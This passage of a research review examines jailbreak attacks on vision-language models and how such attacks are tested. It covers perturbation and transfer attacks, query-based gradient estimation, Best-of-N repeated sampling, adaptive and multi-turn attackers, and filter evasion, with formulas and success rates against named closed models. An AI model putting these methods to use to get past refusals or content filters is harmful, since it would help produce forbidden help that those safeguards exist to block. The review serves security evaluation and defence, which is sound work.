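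A second problem is that tests built on this view may cover even less than the threat model states. The attacker in DAVSP can query the model, so they could revise a picture after each refusal. But Zhang and colleagues tested DAVSP on MM-SafetyBench and FigStep, which are collections of ready-made pictures. In the notation of the previous section, these tests cover an attacker with access "none", although the threat model states "queries".

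Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers may reasonably study attackers with perfect knowledge, but argue that companies have limited money for security and should spend it on likely threats first. They also argue that defences against attackers with limited knowledge deserve study, even if those defences violate Kerckhoffs' principle, because such attackers are common. This is a good argument about what to fix first. It is a weaker reason to leave an attacker out of the tests and then call the defence secure, because an attack can become more likely as soon as someone publishes a tool for it.

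### The cost view

Jain and colleagues want to limit the attacker's computation, counted as the number of times the attacker runs a model, for two reasons. Attacks on text take so much computation that real attackers have to care how much they use, and a defence that greatly increases the amount needed is therefore worth having. Researchers also need some limit to simulate attackers at all.

In 2023, they estimated that existing gradient-guided attacks on text required five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks in computer vision. Their own experiments allowed the attacker 513,000 model evaluations, whereas one to five gradient computations can be enough to fool an image classifier.

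Jain and colleagues tested this idea on a perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. Optimised attack strings often look like gibberish, and the filter caught nearly all of them. When they changed the attack to optimise for probable text as well, the optimiser could not meet both goals, and the attack soon did worse than sending the harmful request alone. The filter also blocked between 6% and 9% of ordinary requests on average, depending on the version, and they considered this too many for the filter to be used on its own.

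*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* combines such a filter with its measure of total computation, so that an attack counts only if its text is fluent enough. To measure fluency, the method uses the frequencies of neighbouring pairs of tokens in a collection of a trillion tokens. For a stretch of eight tokens, which contains seven pairs, the perplexity is

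PPL = (∏ 1 / P(wₙ | wₙ₋₁))^(1/7)

where P(wₙ | wₙ₋₁) is the probability of a token given the one before it. If every token in the stretch had a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity would be 100. The limit is 38,276, which lets through 99.9% of ordinary text, so it excludes only very strange strings.

Adapted attacks still worked under this limit. The strongest of five had an average ASR of 82% across ten open text models, compared with 89% without the limit. This contradicts the more hopeful result from 2023, which the n-gram study attributes to weak attacks. The disagreement shows a general problem with the cost view. The cost of the best known attack is only an upper bound on the cost of a break, and a better attack can lower it.

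The two groups also view the attacker's computation differently. In a smaller test on Llama-2-7B with 50 requests, the n-gram filter cut the ASR from 90% to 62%. A filter that used the language model's own perplexity, like the one from 2023, also cut it to 62%, but attacking it took about 4.5 times as much computation. By Jain and colleagues' standard, the extra computation is a benefit. The n-gram group regards it as "security by obscurity", because it makes the model's weaknesses harder for researchers to find without making the model more robust. The group uses computation to compare attacks fairly and does not count it as protection.

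Nasr and colleagues do not accept the computation an attack requires as protection unless it is enormous, as in cryptography, which depends on computations too large for anyone to carry out. They would not call a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in 24 hours, and their own tests assume an attacker with plentiful computing power. Their objection is stronger when an attacker can reuse a jailbreak. If finding a universal jailbreak takes F units of computation and each use takes c, then n answers take an average of F/n + c each, so a large F protects little when n is large.

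An attacker's effort is also hard to express in a single number. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded completely, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners used the fewest queries, but they were a team of two and finished on day 42, while a one-person team had finished by day 12 with 608 queries. The winners spent some of that time waiting to see how others did, so 42 days overstates their work. The team with almost 10,000 queries had probably automated them and may have spent the least human effort.

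Supporters of the cost view can answer that no defence is foolproof and that security measures exist to raise the attacker's cost, as Apruzzese and colleagues also believe. Others can at least check a claim such as "no attack we tried succeeded within 10,000 queries". For VLMs, however, the budget has to be based on attacks on images, because the difficulty of attacking text doesn't protect a model when the attacker can upload a picture. Jain and colleagues note that models that accept images were the first language models that optimisers could easily attack.

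### Where the views disagree

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much a company should spend to guard against an unlikely disaster. The rest is about four questions that experiments can help answer.

**Do attacks built with full access reach closed models?** *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) assumes an attacker who cannot see inside the target but can train on open VLMs. The attacker looks for a single image that works with many requests and on models it was not built for. The paper describes this as close to real deployments, where the commercial model is closed but many open ones are available. One of the main arguments for the deployment view is the contrary claim that gradient attacks transfer poorly.

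If transfer works reliably, an attacker who has only an interface can still use gradients by computing them on another model. If transfer mostly fails, full-access tests exaggerate the danger to a hosted service, though they still matter where the service uses a public encoder. Zhao and colleagues succeeded on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is a reason not to dismiss transfer altogether.

**Does automation let weak attackers use strong attacks?** Palit and Woods exclude gradient attacks partly because these require expertise, but software can replace that expertise. Palit and Woods generated some of their own test prompts with ready-made attack programs, which an ordinary user could also run.

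*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to the claim that real attackers do not compute gradients. An attacker without gradients could use fuzzing, trying many random changes and keeping the best. The paper models this attacker as running nearly the same search as a gradient attacker, but with random choices instead of gradients to guide it. This will probably take more attempts, which an operator can make difficult. Facebook's first layer, for instance, exists to stop automated behaviour, including rapid repeated queries. Whether the attack is practical against a particular service therefore depends on the service's usage limits as well as the attacker's software.

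Jain and colleagues see little value in making attacks on language models invisible, since people do not check the inputs. If the same holds for uploaded pictures, a jailbreaker can use an image of obvious noise, and a defence tested only on faint pixel changes has not been tested against this easier attack. Carlini and colleagues defend tests with small changes because they are precisely defined and a model that fails them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. Passing these tests does not show that a model would withstand those conditions.

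Automatic filters can still force attackers to disguise their attacks. The n-gram filter stopped the two strongest text attacks almost completely until researchers adapted them. With a stricter limit that rejected 5% of ordinary text, researchers struggled to get even the adapted version of the best attack above a 25% success rate on Llama-2-7B. However, such a filter can also block many legitimate users. At the looser setting, it rejected 0.3% of a set of test requests in English but 69% of the same requests in Finnish. An image filter would need similar testing on unusual but innocent pictures, such as scans, medical images and abstract art.

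In principle, a defence that withstands attackers with full access to the model also withstands those with less, but a test shows only that particular attacks failed. Carlini and colleagues describe defences that distort the model's gradients, so that a gradient search fails to find harmful inputs that still exist. Someone without gradients may find those inputs by querying the model, so such a defence could pass a careless full-access test and still fail against an ordinary user.

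Researchers can check in two ways whether an attack on an image classifier was strong enough to be informative. The attack should succeed more often with more computation, and almost every time if it can change the image without limit. Schwinn and colleagues warn that the second check does not work for text models, because even unlimited automated attacks often fail without considerable manual effort. A tester who has a VLM's parameters may be able to restore this check by letting the attack change pixels freely. If the attack still fails, the tester should suspect that it is too weak before concluding that the defence works.

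## Whether attacks built with model access work on closed models

The developer of a hosted model should give more weight to gradient attacks if images built on open models also work on closed ones. The published results depend heavily on what a study counts as success. Researchers can now often make a closed model misdescribe a picture, but they have had much less success using an altered picture alone to make it give forbidden help.

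### What transfer requires

A perturbation attack starts with an image x, a harmful request t and a target answer y. The attacker looks for a nearby image x′ that makes the target answer as probable as possible:

maximise log p(y | x′, t) over all x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Here p is the probability that the attacked model gives to the target answer, and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. *FORCE* (Lin, Paren and colleagues, 2025) uses a short phrase of agreement as the target answer, because a model that has begun to agree will often go on to comply. The log-probability of the phrase is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it.

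In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the gradient of this sum on a surrogate model and sends the finished image to a target with different parameters. The changes to the image have to survive any resizing by the target service and affect the target's internal representation much as they affected the surrogate's. The target then has to give a harmful answer. In *Jailbreak Connectivity*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) split this last step into answering instead of refusing and including the harmful content in the answer. They found that an image tuned only to avoid refusal can lose the harmful meaning, so the model gives a safe or irrelevant reply.

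A hosted service may also run the answer through a filter before the user sees it. If the filter processes only text, the altered image has no direct effect on it.

### Failed transfer in 2024

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 open VLMs, including 18 they created. They optimised each image to work with many harmful requests, and used Claude 3 Opus to score how harmful and useful the answers were. An image optimised on one VLM always jailbroke that VLM within 500 gradient steps, but had little or no effect on any other, even one that shared its image encoder or language model.

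Building the image on eight models at once did not make it work on other models either. Each of three such images jailbroke all eight models it was built on but failed on every other model. Longer optimisation did not change this.

The researchers then tried easier cases, including four VLMs that had started from the same encoder, language model and connector and differed only in some extra training data. An image built on one of them raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was built for. Training a single VLM for longer also weakened the attack. After three passes over the training data instead of one, the score was about 40%, close to the 30% the model scored without an attack.

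Attack images built on eight close relatives of the target model worked almost as well as images built on the target itself. The exception was that no image transferred to a target whose developers had trained the connector separately before training it together with the language model.

An outsider rarely has eight models closely related to a closed model, so these results favour the developer of a hosted service. However, all the targets were open models, and each image had to work with many requests, which a jailbreaker doesn't need if they can make a new image for each request. Schaeffer and colleagues state that they do not claim transfer attacks are impossible. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024) also found that its images did not transfer between models that process pictures and text in one shared stream of tokens.

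Lin and colleagues offer an explanation for why these images can fail on other models. They built images on LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model, and found that the attack broke when they changed the pixels by about 8 steps out of 255 in an unfavourable direction, or the model's parameters by 0.0002. Switching to a different model is a far larger change. The attack also relied increasingly on fine detail as the optimisation went on, and after 750 updates, removing a single band of fine detail made it fail. Extra computation can therefore make an image work better on the model it was built on without making it work any better on the target.

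Later attacks try to avoid depending on the quirks of one model. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* randomly moves, rotates and rescales the image during the search, and penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. It also rewards answers with the intended meaning, not just one exact wording. These changes tend to produce robust structures, such as letters or shapes, instead of fragile noise. Built with a single surrogate model, the attack had a higher average ASR on unseen models than earlier gradient attacks did.

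### What later studies count as success

Success rates in later studies range from under 1% to 77%, and much of this spread comes from differences in the researchers' goals. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model describe a different picture from the one a person would see. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) tried to plant a chosen phrase in the answer to an innocent question. Lin and colleagues tried to get harmful answers, as did Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Multi-Faceted Attack*.

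| Study | Images built on | Tested on | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Three public CLIP encoders | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash | The description matches another picture, chosen by the attacker | 44.5%, 76.8%, 50.8% |
| Liu and Lao | Two to four small open VLMs | The same VLMs | The answer contains anything related to the chosen phrase | 0.756% |
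| Yang and colleagues, image alone | MiniGPT-4's encoder | Five other open VLMs | A harmful answer | 53.5% (14.5% without the attack) |
| Lin and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | A harmful answer to at least one of 100 images | 1–3%, 1–5%, 6–19% |

Yuan and colleagues' results are good evidence that altering pictures can change how closed models perceive them. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of pictures and altered one in each pair to resemble the other, changing each pixel value by at most 16 steps out of 255. Each model described both pictures, and GPT-4o judged whether the descriptions were similar enough for the attack to count as a success. Four older methods succeeded 0% or 1% of the time on the same closed models. Letting the models reason before answering made little difference, perhaps because the reasoning starts from what the model has already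 misperceived.

The attack needed several surrogate encoders. With one instead of three, its success rate fell to 6% on GPT-5.4, 23% on Claude and 14% on Gemini.

These tests involved no harmful requests, so the models had nothing to refuse. It is also unclear how much a jailbreaker would gain from the technique. Someone who wants to give a model a particular picture can usually upload it. Disguising it helps only if a check between the upload and the model would block the original but not the disguised version. The technique is more useful to a third party who has to get a picture past an innocent user.

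### Changing an answer and controlling it

Liu and Lao measured separately whether an altered picture changes a model's answer and whether it inserts the attacker's content into that answer. They chose seven target phrases, such as an instruction to visit a website, and hid them in seven ordinary pictures. They then compared the models' answers to the altered and unaltered pictures across 6,615 pairs.

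A simple comparison of the wording showed that 66.4% of answers changed. A language model judge rated the change as substantial in 46.6% of cases. Only 50 answers (0.756%) contained anything related to the target phrase, and two contained the phrase itself. Counting every changed answer as a success would give an attack success rate of 66.4%, even though the attack almost never produced what the attacker wanted.

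These averages combine very different results. Of the four models, BLIP-2 gave the same answers throughout, while the other three changed theirs in at least 98.6% of pairs. Most of the answers with related content came from pictures of documents or from questions that prompted the model to copy out text. For example, one picture of a bill was altered to make the model ask for a card number, but the model described account details that were not on the bill.

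The gap between changing an answer and controlling it will not be this wide for every attack. Liu and Lao built an image that carried the phrase, then used a ready-made program to transfer its effect to an ordinary photograph. They think this transfer lost much of the detail. In the *Robust CLIP* experiment described earlier, an attacker with full access made LLaVA output a chosen sentence every time. Liu and Lao's 0.756% is also not a jailbreak rate, because they planted phrases instead of seeking forbidden help. They tried one of their most successful images on GPT-4o, whose answer mentioned the distortion but did not include the phrase. They ran this test only once and did not save a transcript.

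### Harmful answers from open and closed models

Yang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that an altered image can produce harmful answers from unseen models. Their complete attack combines a misleading text prompt, a string designed to fool content filters, and an altered image. In one experiment they used only the image, which they had built with MiniGPT-4's encoder. Among the five other open models, the rate of harmful answers rose most on mPLUG-Owl2, from 25% to 85%. On Llama 3.2, it rose only from 10% to 17.5%.

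This contradicts the almost complete failure that Schaeffer and colleagues found. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised an image to make particular answers more likely, which involves the whole model. Yang and colleagues optimised the image's vectors to resemble those of a harmful written instruction, which involves only the encoder and connector. Images made this second way may transfer more easily if different encoders represent pictures in similar ways. This is a guess, because none of these studies compared the two objectives on the same models.

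Lin and colleagues also got many harmful answers from older open models. On one set of requests, at least one of their 100 images worked for 69% of requests to LLaVA-1.6 and 92% of requests to InstructBLIP. The closed models in the table resisted the same attack far better. *FORCE* reports an average relative improvement of 70% over a standard gradient attack on closed models, but the absolute difference on GPT-5 was small. The standard attack succeeded on 1%, 0% and 1% of requests in three sets, and the improved attack on 2%, 1% and 3%. With about 100 requests per set, the improved attack succeeded on one or two more requests in each.

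Yang and colleagues tested Qi and colleagues' older perturbation attack on nine commercial models, with five people judging each answer. The altered image got harmful answers to between 0% and 25% of requests, averaging about 12%. The typographic attack FigStep averaged about 16%, and most of the difference came from one model, Grok-2-Vision. On these models, access to a surrogate's gradients gave the attacker no advantage over someone who could put text in an image.

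The complete attack by Yang and colleagues did much better, getting harmful answers from GPT-4.1 for 20% of requests. But it also included the text prompt and the string for fooling filters, so the result is evidence about combined attacks and cannot show how much the image contributed.

Newer results are less reassuring. *Jailbreak Connectivity*, by Zhang and colleagues, compares a new attack with FigStep on GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest closed models in any of these studies. The new attack's success rate was 24.69 percentage points higher than FigStep's on GPT-5.6 and 27.34 points higher on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Since a success rate can't be negative, the new attack succeeded on at least about a quarter of the requests to each model.

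Two things complicate this result. The first is that the attack relies on the target's replies as well as on transfer. It uses a collection of those replies to train small classifiers that predict which images the target will answer and which will lead to harmful content. In the notation used earlier, the attacker's access is therefore "queries", not "none".

Zhang and colleagues' results are also harder to interpret because they used MM-SafetyBench. Even without an attack, models sometimes answer its requests in ways that a judge marks as harmful. Chen, Wang and Wei (2024) found in *Zer0-Jack* that GPT-4o did this for 33.3% of a sample when given only the typed requests. A success rate on this benchmark means little without the rate for the same requests paired with an ordinary picture.

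Zhang and colleagues also found two images that worked on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, and a curved path of gradually changing images between them. All 21 images they sampled from the path worked, compared with 12 of 21 on a straight line. This result is compatible with the fragile attacks that Lin and colleagues describe, since a region of working images can be narrow in most directions and still be long. Blocking known attack images will not achieve much, because an attacker who has found two can use such a path to produce many more.

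### Closed products built on public encoders

If a closed product uses a public image encoder, an attacker has access to part of the target and does not have to rely entirely on a surrogate. Zini and colleagues showed on open VLMs that access to the encoder is enough to spoil the model's description of an image, but not to control that description reliably.

The evidence on jailbreaks is mixed. Schaeffer and colleagues found that their images transferred no better between models that shared an encoder. The attack could fail even between two models with the same starting parameters if their developers had trained the connector differently. An image that depends on the whole surrogate model can fail because of changes after the encoder.

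Yang and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from their results. They warn of a "monoculture", in which many products rely on similar visual representations, so one image can affect many of them. The attack of Yuan and colleagues supports part of this, because it needed only three public encoders to mislead closed models from several companies. But the companies do not publish the designs of their visual systems, so the tests do not show whether those models use a related encoder or have only learned to represent images in a similar way.

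The part between the encoder and the language model may offer some protection. In Liu and Lao's tests, BLIP-2's answers never changed. BLIP-2 shrinks each picture, which smooths out fine changes, and then compresses it into 32 vectors before the language model receives it. Liu and Lao suggest both steps as possible reasons for the result, and also that their attack may have been badly suited to this design, but they have not tested which explanation is correct.

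None of these experiments involves an attack on a closed product known to use a particular public encoder. The company that makes such a product can run this test more easily than anyone else, because it knows which encoder the product uses and whether that encoder has been trained further. It can build attack images with the public version and send them to its own service. Until it does, its threat model should list the attacker's access as "partial", since an attacker may guess the encoder or find it named in the product's documentation.

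### Estimating gradients from queries

Zer0-Jack, the attack by Chen and colleagues, needs no surrogate. It estimates the gradient by slightly changing the picture in a random direction u, then in the opposite direction, and comparing the target's results:

estimated gradient = [L(x + λu) − L(x − λu)] / (2λ) × u

L measures how unlikely the target answer is, and λ is the size of the change. If a change in one direction makes the target answer more likely, the attacker moves the picture that way and repeats. A picture has so many pixel values that a single random direction gives a very noisy estimate, so Zer0-Jack works on one small patch at a time. Each pass over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes 98 queries with patches of 32 by 32.

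On small open models from 2023, this attack worked about as well as one using the true gradient. It jailbroke MiniGPT-4 on 95% of requests, compared with 93% for an attacker with full access. On GPT-4o, it succeeded 69% of the time, while the same text prompt succeeded 30% of the time alone and 18% with an unaltered picture. The queries cost about $0.80 per request. The text prompt was already known to help with jailbreaking, and without it the attack needed far more queries.

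Chen and colleagues also tested images built on MiniGPT-4 directly on GPT-4o, using the requests from MM-SafetyBench. The ASR was 51.8%, compared with 40.5% for the original pictures, a gain of 11 percentage points. Optimising directly against GPT-4o added 51 points on the other set of requests. The comparison is rough because the sets differ, but it suggests that feedback from the target raised the ASR much more than transfer from a surrogate did.

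To calculate L, the attacker needs the probabilities of the tokens in the target answer, which a plain text reply does not contain. OpenAI's API returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, but Chen and colleagues used another API setting to obtain the missing ones. Their attack cannot run against a chat website or against an API that returns no probabilities.

An operator can therefore remove this route by withholding probabilities, or make it harder by limiting the settings that reveal them. This also affects developers who use the probabilities for legitimate purposes. Neither measure protects against attacks that learn from the text of the replies, including the classifiers of Zhang and colleagues, which need only a record of whether the model answered and whether the answer was harmful.

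### A test that would settle the question

To decide how much weight to give gradient attacks, the developer of a hosted model needs to know how often they produce forbidden help from the complete service, with its filters on. Filters can change the success rate considerably. In tests by Yang and colleagues, GPTFuzzer, an automated text attack, succeeded on at least 37.5% of requests to every open model by human judgement and on none of the requests to GPT-4.1. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to content moderation. Similarly, the image attack that works best on a model without filters may not work best on the complete service.

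The test should send the same forbidden requests under several conditions, with the same number of attempts in each:

- the request with an unaltered picture;
- the request as a typographic attack;
- the request with an image built only on surrogates;
- the request with an image built on surrogates and then revised using the target's replies.

The difference between the first and third conditions measures transfer. Comparing the second and third shows whether gradients give an attacker any advantage over a picture of text. The fourth condition represents a different kind of attacker, and combining its results with those of the third would make transfer look stronger than it is. If the service uses a public encoder, the test needs another condition with images built on that encoder. The judge should count an attack as successful only if the answer provides the forbidden help, not if the model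 merely changes its description or agrees to help.

Detecting rare successes takes many requests. If an attack fails on all of 100 independent requests, its true success rate could be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 1,000 requests, the upper limit falls to 0.3%. Whether 3% is acceptable depends on the harm and on how many people can use the attack.

Clear success in the third condition would be a reason to run full-access tests even for a hosted model. Clear failure would justify giving those tests less weight for a while, but not dropping them, because the success rate of methods for misleading closed models about pictures rose from almost zero to between 44% and 77% within a few years. The developer would have to repeat the test whenever a better transfer method appears or the model changes.

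## How automation and repeated attempts change the success rate

A test on 100 requests can miss a 3% success rate, and anyone with an account can usually send a request again. If every attempt had a 3% chance of working, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. A low success rate therefore gives less protection as the number of attempts grows, and software lets an attacker make many attempts with little effort.

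### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, and that the outcome of one attempt has no effect on the next. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is

success after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.02, an attacker who makes k = 50 attempts succeeds at least once about 64% of the time. For an even chance of success, the attacker needs roughly 0.69/p attempts. That is 35 attempts if p is 2%, and about 350 if a better defence lowers p to 0.2%. Whether the extra attempts deter an attacker depends on the time and money each one takes and on whether the operator notices them.

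This calculation assumes the same p for every request, but models refuse some requests more reliably than others. Suppose p is 0.04 for half of the requests and 0 for the other half. The average is still 0.02, so a test with one attempt per request gives the same ASR as before. After 50 attempts, the attacker has succeeded on 87% of the vulnerable half and none of the rest, or about 44% overall. Further attempts can raise this to at most 50%, whereas the rate would approach 100% if every request had p = 0.02.

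A one-attempt ASR can rank two defences in the wrong order. Suppose defence A gives every request a 2% chance of success per attempt. Defence B blocks 90% of requests completely, but each attempt at the other 10% has a 50% chance of success. After one attempt per request, the ASR is 2% for A and 5% for B, so A looks better. B is better from the sixth attempt onwards, and after 50 attempts the rates are 64% for A and 10% for B. The one-attempt figures can't predict this because they don't show how the successes are spread across requests.

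Real attempts are not fully independent. If a service always picks the model's most likely next word, the same input gets nearly the same reply every time, so repeating it achieves little. But an attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula predicts.

### Random variation at scale

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured how often an attacker can succeed through repeated attempts alone. Their software writes a harmful request in an image, randomly varies the image's appearance, and tries again until the model gives a harmful answer or the attempts run out. It uses no gradients and does not adjust later attempts in response to refusals.

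The researchers tested six VLMs, all from 2024, with up to 7,200 pictures for each of 159 requests. The attack success rate was 88% on Claude 3 Opus, 67% on GPT-4o mini, 56% on GPT-4o, 46% on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 33% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 25% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. People checked every answer that the automatic judge had marked as harmful, but they counted an answer as a success even if the harmful information was incomplete. The researchers switched off Gemini's optional safety filter, reasoning that an attacker would do the same.

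The study's best-known success rates, 89% on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are for typed text and 10,000 attempts. With 7,200 attempts on GPT-4o, text succeeded on 87% of requests and pictures on 56%. Pictures are easier than text to attack with gradients, but this attacker changed each picture's appearance at random and didn't use gradients, so pictures gave no advantage.

The attack depended on varying the image between attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never gave a harmful answer when the researchers sent it the same plain picture of each request 500 times.

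Hughes and colleagues found that the ASR rises with the number of attempts N approximately as a power law:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

The constants a and b differ between models. If b is 0.3, for example, ten times as many attempts halve the left-hand side, so an attack with an ASR of 10% would reach about 32%. With a hundred times as many attempts, it would reach about 56%. Each further gain takes more attempts than the last, but the curve has no plateau below 100%.

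A tester can use such a curve to estimate the success rate of an attacker who can make more attempts. The researchers used the first 1,000 attempts to predict the image ASR after 7,200, with an average error of 6.3 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for models with a high final ASR.

The study reports dollar costs only for text attacks. On GPT-4o, 100 attempts cost about $9 and reached an ASR of 49%, while 10,000 cost $866 and reached 89%. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10,000 attempts cost $1,352. These costs include the language model that judged the answers, which made up 95% of the total for the cheapest targets. Someone attacking by hand would read the replies instead, but probably not 10,000 of them, so an automated attacker needs an automatic judge as well as a way to generate attempts.

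An input that had worked once usually failed when the researchers sent it again, so most successes were partly luck. On average, a successful picture produced a harmful answer in 25% of later tries, compared with 30% for text and 15% for audio. Each picture also contained one specific request, so it would not work for a different one.

Random variation became more efficient when combined with another technique. When the request in each picture included a prefix optimised by a language model, the attack success rate for images on Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 32% to 70%.

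### Why success rises slowly

If every request had the same chance p of succeeding on each attempt, the share that had not yet succeeded would shrink by the same factor each time, and nearly all would soon succeed. Hughes and colleagues measured a much slower rise in the success rate, which suggests that some requests are far harder than others. In their text experiments, requests that were hard on one model tended to be hard on others, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8.

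Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, turns this idea into a model of repeated sampling. The attacker makes N random variations of a request and asks for M replies to each. Let p(b, a) be the chance that a reply to variation a of request b is harmful. The overall success rate is then

ASR(N, M) = average over b of { 1 − [average over a of (1 − p(b, a))^M]^N }

The inner average is the chance that all M replies to one variation are safe. Raising it to the power N gives the chance that all N variations fail, and the outer average is taken over the requests. With M = 1, this is the calculation from the start of the section, with a separate p for each request.

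To explain where these probabilities come from, Biroli borrows from the physics of particles that escape over an energy barrier:

p(b, a) = exp(−α(b) − η(b, a)/T)

Here α(b) is a fixed barrier for the request, η(b, a) is an extra barrier that changes at random with each variation, and T is the temperature setting. Five numbers describe how the barriers vary across requests. Biroli fitted these numbers to attacks with up to 100 variations and could then predict the results of attacks with 10,000.

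The fitted values show how much the spread in barriers matters. A single attempt has a similar chance of succeeding on the typical request for two of the models, about 6% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 5% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. But the barriers vary more than three times as much on Llama. For a request harder than 95% of the others, the chance per attempt works out at about 0.3% on Llama and 1.9% on Qwen. After 100 variations, the attacker would succeed on such a request about 25% of the time on Llama and 85% on Qwen. These figures do not mean Llama is safer, because Biroli set the strength of the random changes separately for each model.

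Biroli disputes that the ASR follows a true power law. In Biroli's model, the exponent slowly grows with N, so an attacker with a very large budget succeeds more often than a power law fitted to a small budget would predict. That may be why the forecasts by Hughes and colleagues were too low for the more vulnerable models. The experiments covered five open text models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and mostly added noise to the vectors that represent the words. Nobody has fitted Biroli's model to image attacks. It also assumes that the variations are independent, so it does not apply to attackers who learn from the replies.

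### Attackers that adapt

IDEATOR, the attack in which one VLM refines images and text against another, needs far fewer attempts. *IDEATOR* reports an ASR of 94% on MiniGPT-4 with an average of 5.34 queries. The attacker could try up to seven strategies for three rounds each. The low number of queries is partly due to the weak defences of MiniGPT-4, a 2023 model that gave harmful answers to 35% of the same requests without any attack.

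Cui and colleagues provide a better comparison, because they ran several attacks on newer models using the same 1,680 requests. Four of the attacks use fixed templates, and two, IDEATOR and VisCo, rewrite the picture and text after each refusal. They also tested their own attacker, which had improved its strategy and parameters in advance. A round in the table is one exchange between attacker and target.

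| Attack | Rounds per request | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Pro preview | Seed 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 1 | 10–14% | 4% | 9–23% |
| VisCo | 4 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| IDEATOR | 3 | 62% | 57% | 63% |
| Trained attacker | 2 | 82% | 79% | 83% |

GPT-4o was two years old at the time of these tests, while ByteDance's Seed 2.0 came out in 2026. The Gemini figure for templates leaves out FigStep because the paper lists identical FigStep results for Gemini and GPT-4o in all 13 harm categories, probably by mistake.

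Of the attacks that adapt, the trained attacker had the highest success rate and used the fewest rounds (two), so the number of attempts alone is a poor guide to an attacker's strength. This count excludes everything the attacker did during training. Before training, the same model with a generic strategy succeeded on 35% of requests to GPT-4o. A better written strategy alone raised this to 69%, and training the model's parameters as well raised it to 82%.

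The attacker was trained only against GPT-4o but worked about as well on Gemini and Seed. Someone can therefore train an attacker heavily on one service and then make only a couple of attempts per request on another. The second company's usage limits will do little to stop this, and its records will contain only the finished attack.

The same study shows that the ranking of real defences can depend on the attacker. On GPT-4o, IDEATOR had an ASR of 41% against the filter Llama Guard 4 and 43% against VLMGuard-R1, which rewrites the prompt. The trained attacker had an ASR of 54% against Llama Guard 4 and 49% against VLMGuard-R1. Cui and colleagues had not adapted the attacker to either defence.

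### Attacks spread over a conversation

Some attackers use several messages to work towards one harmful answer. A ten-message conversation counts as one attempt in the formula because it has one goal and one outcome, but the operator sees ten messages. A specification should state both the number of conversations and their maximum length.

Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Exclusivity Attacks*, trained a small open model to plan a conversation of up to ten turns before sending the first message. In their semantic image attack, MM-Plan, the harm depends on details of a technical picture, such as a floor plan. The plan also specifies changes to the picture, such as cropping it.

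On 320 test cases, MM-Plan succeeded 46.3% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 43.8% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 13.8% on GPT-5, all released in 2025. Crescendo, an older attack that escalates from one message to the next, succeeded 18.1%, 15.9% and 3.1% of the time on the same models, in that order. On Claude, MM-Plan also used nearly half as many turns as Crescendo. When the researchers sent the harmful question directly, the models gave a harmful answer in 8.4%, 9.7% and 0.6% of cases. GPT-5 was much harder to attack than the other two models, but MM-Plan still succeeded on it more than four times as often as Crescendo.

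The 46.3% success rate depends on practice against the target model. The researchers trained the planner on 80 cases, going through them ten times and trying four plans per case each time, for a total of about 3,200 conversations. A planner that had practised only on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, succeeded on 29.7% of cases against Claude. This lower figure applies to an attacker who has to avoid attention while preparing, because they can do all the practice on their own computer.

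The planner had only 4 billion parameters, and doubling its size raised the success rate on Claude by about one percentage point. Before training, the planner succeeded on 9.7% of cases. GPT-5 refused to plan any of the 320 attacks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused nearly all of them. These refusals stop people from using the strongest commercial models to plan attacks, but people can still train a small open model to do it.

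A multi-turn attack can also succeed without adapting to the model's replies. *Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attack in Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Das, Jawad and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed sequence of three messages with one picture. By the third message, the ASR was 77.3% on GPT-4o, 82.3% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 91.5% on a small LLaVA model. Two single-message attacks on GPT-4o reached 12% and 20% on the same requests. The target models were already old when the study appeared in January 2026. The researchers counted an answer as harmful if either of two judges gave it a high score.

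The attacker makes the harmful request outright only in the third message, so the ASR would probably rise from the second message to the third even if the model's resistance stayed the same. Das and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that resistance weakens over the conversation, but their study is better evidence that a short script can replace an AI attacker against weakly defended models.

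### Counting the cost in calls to the target

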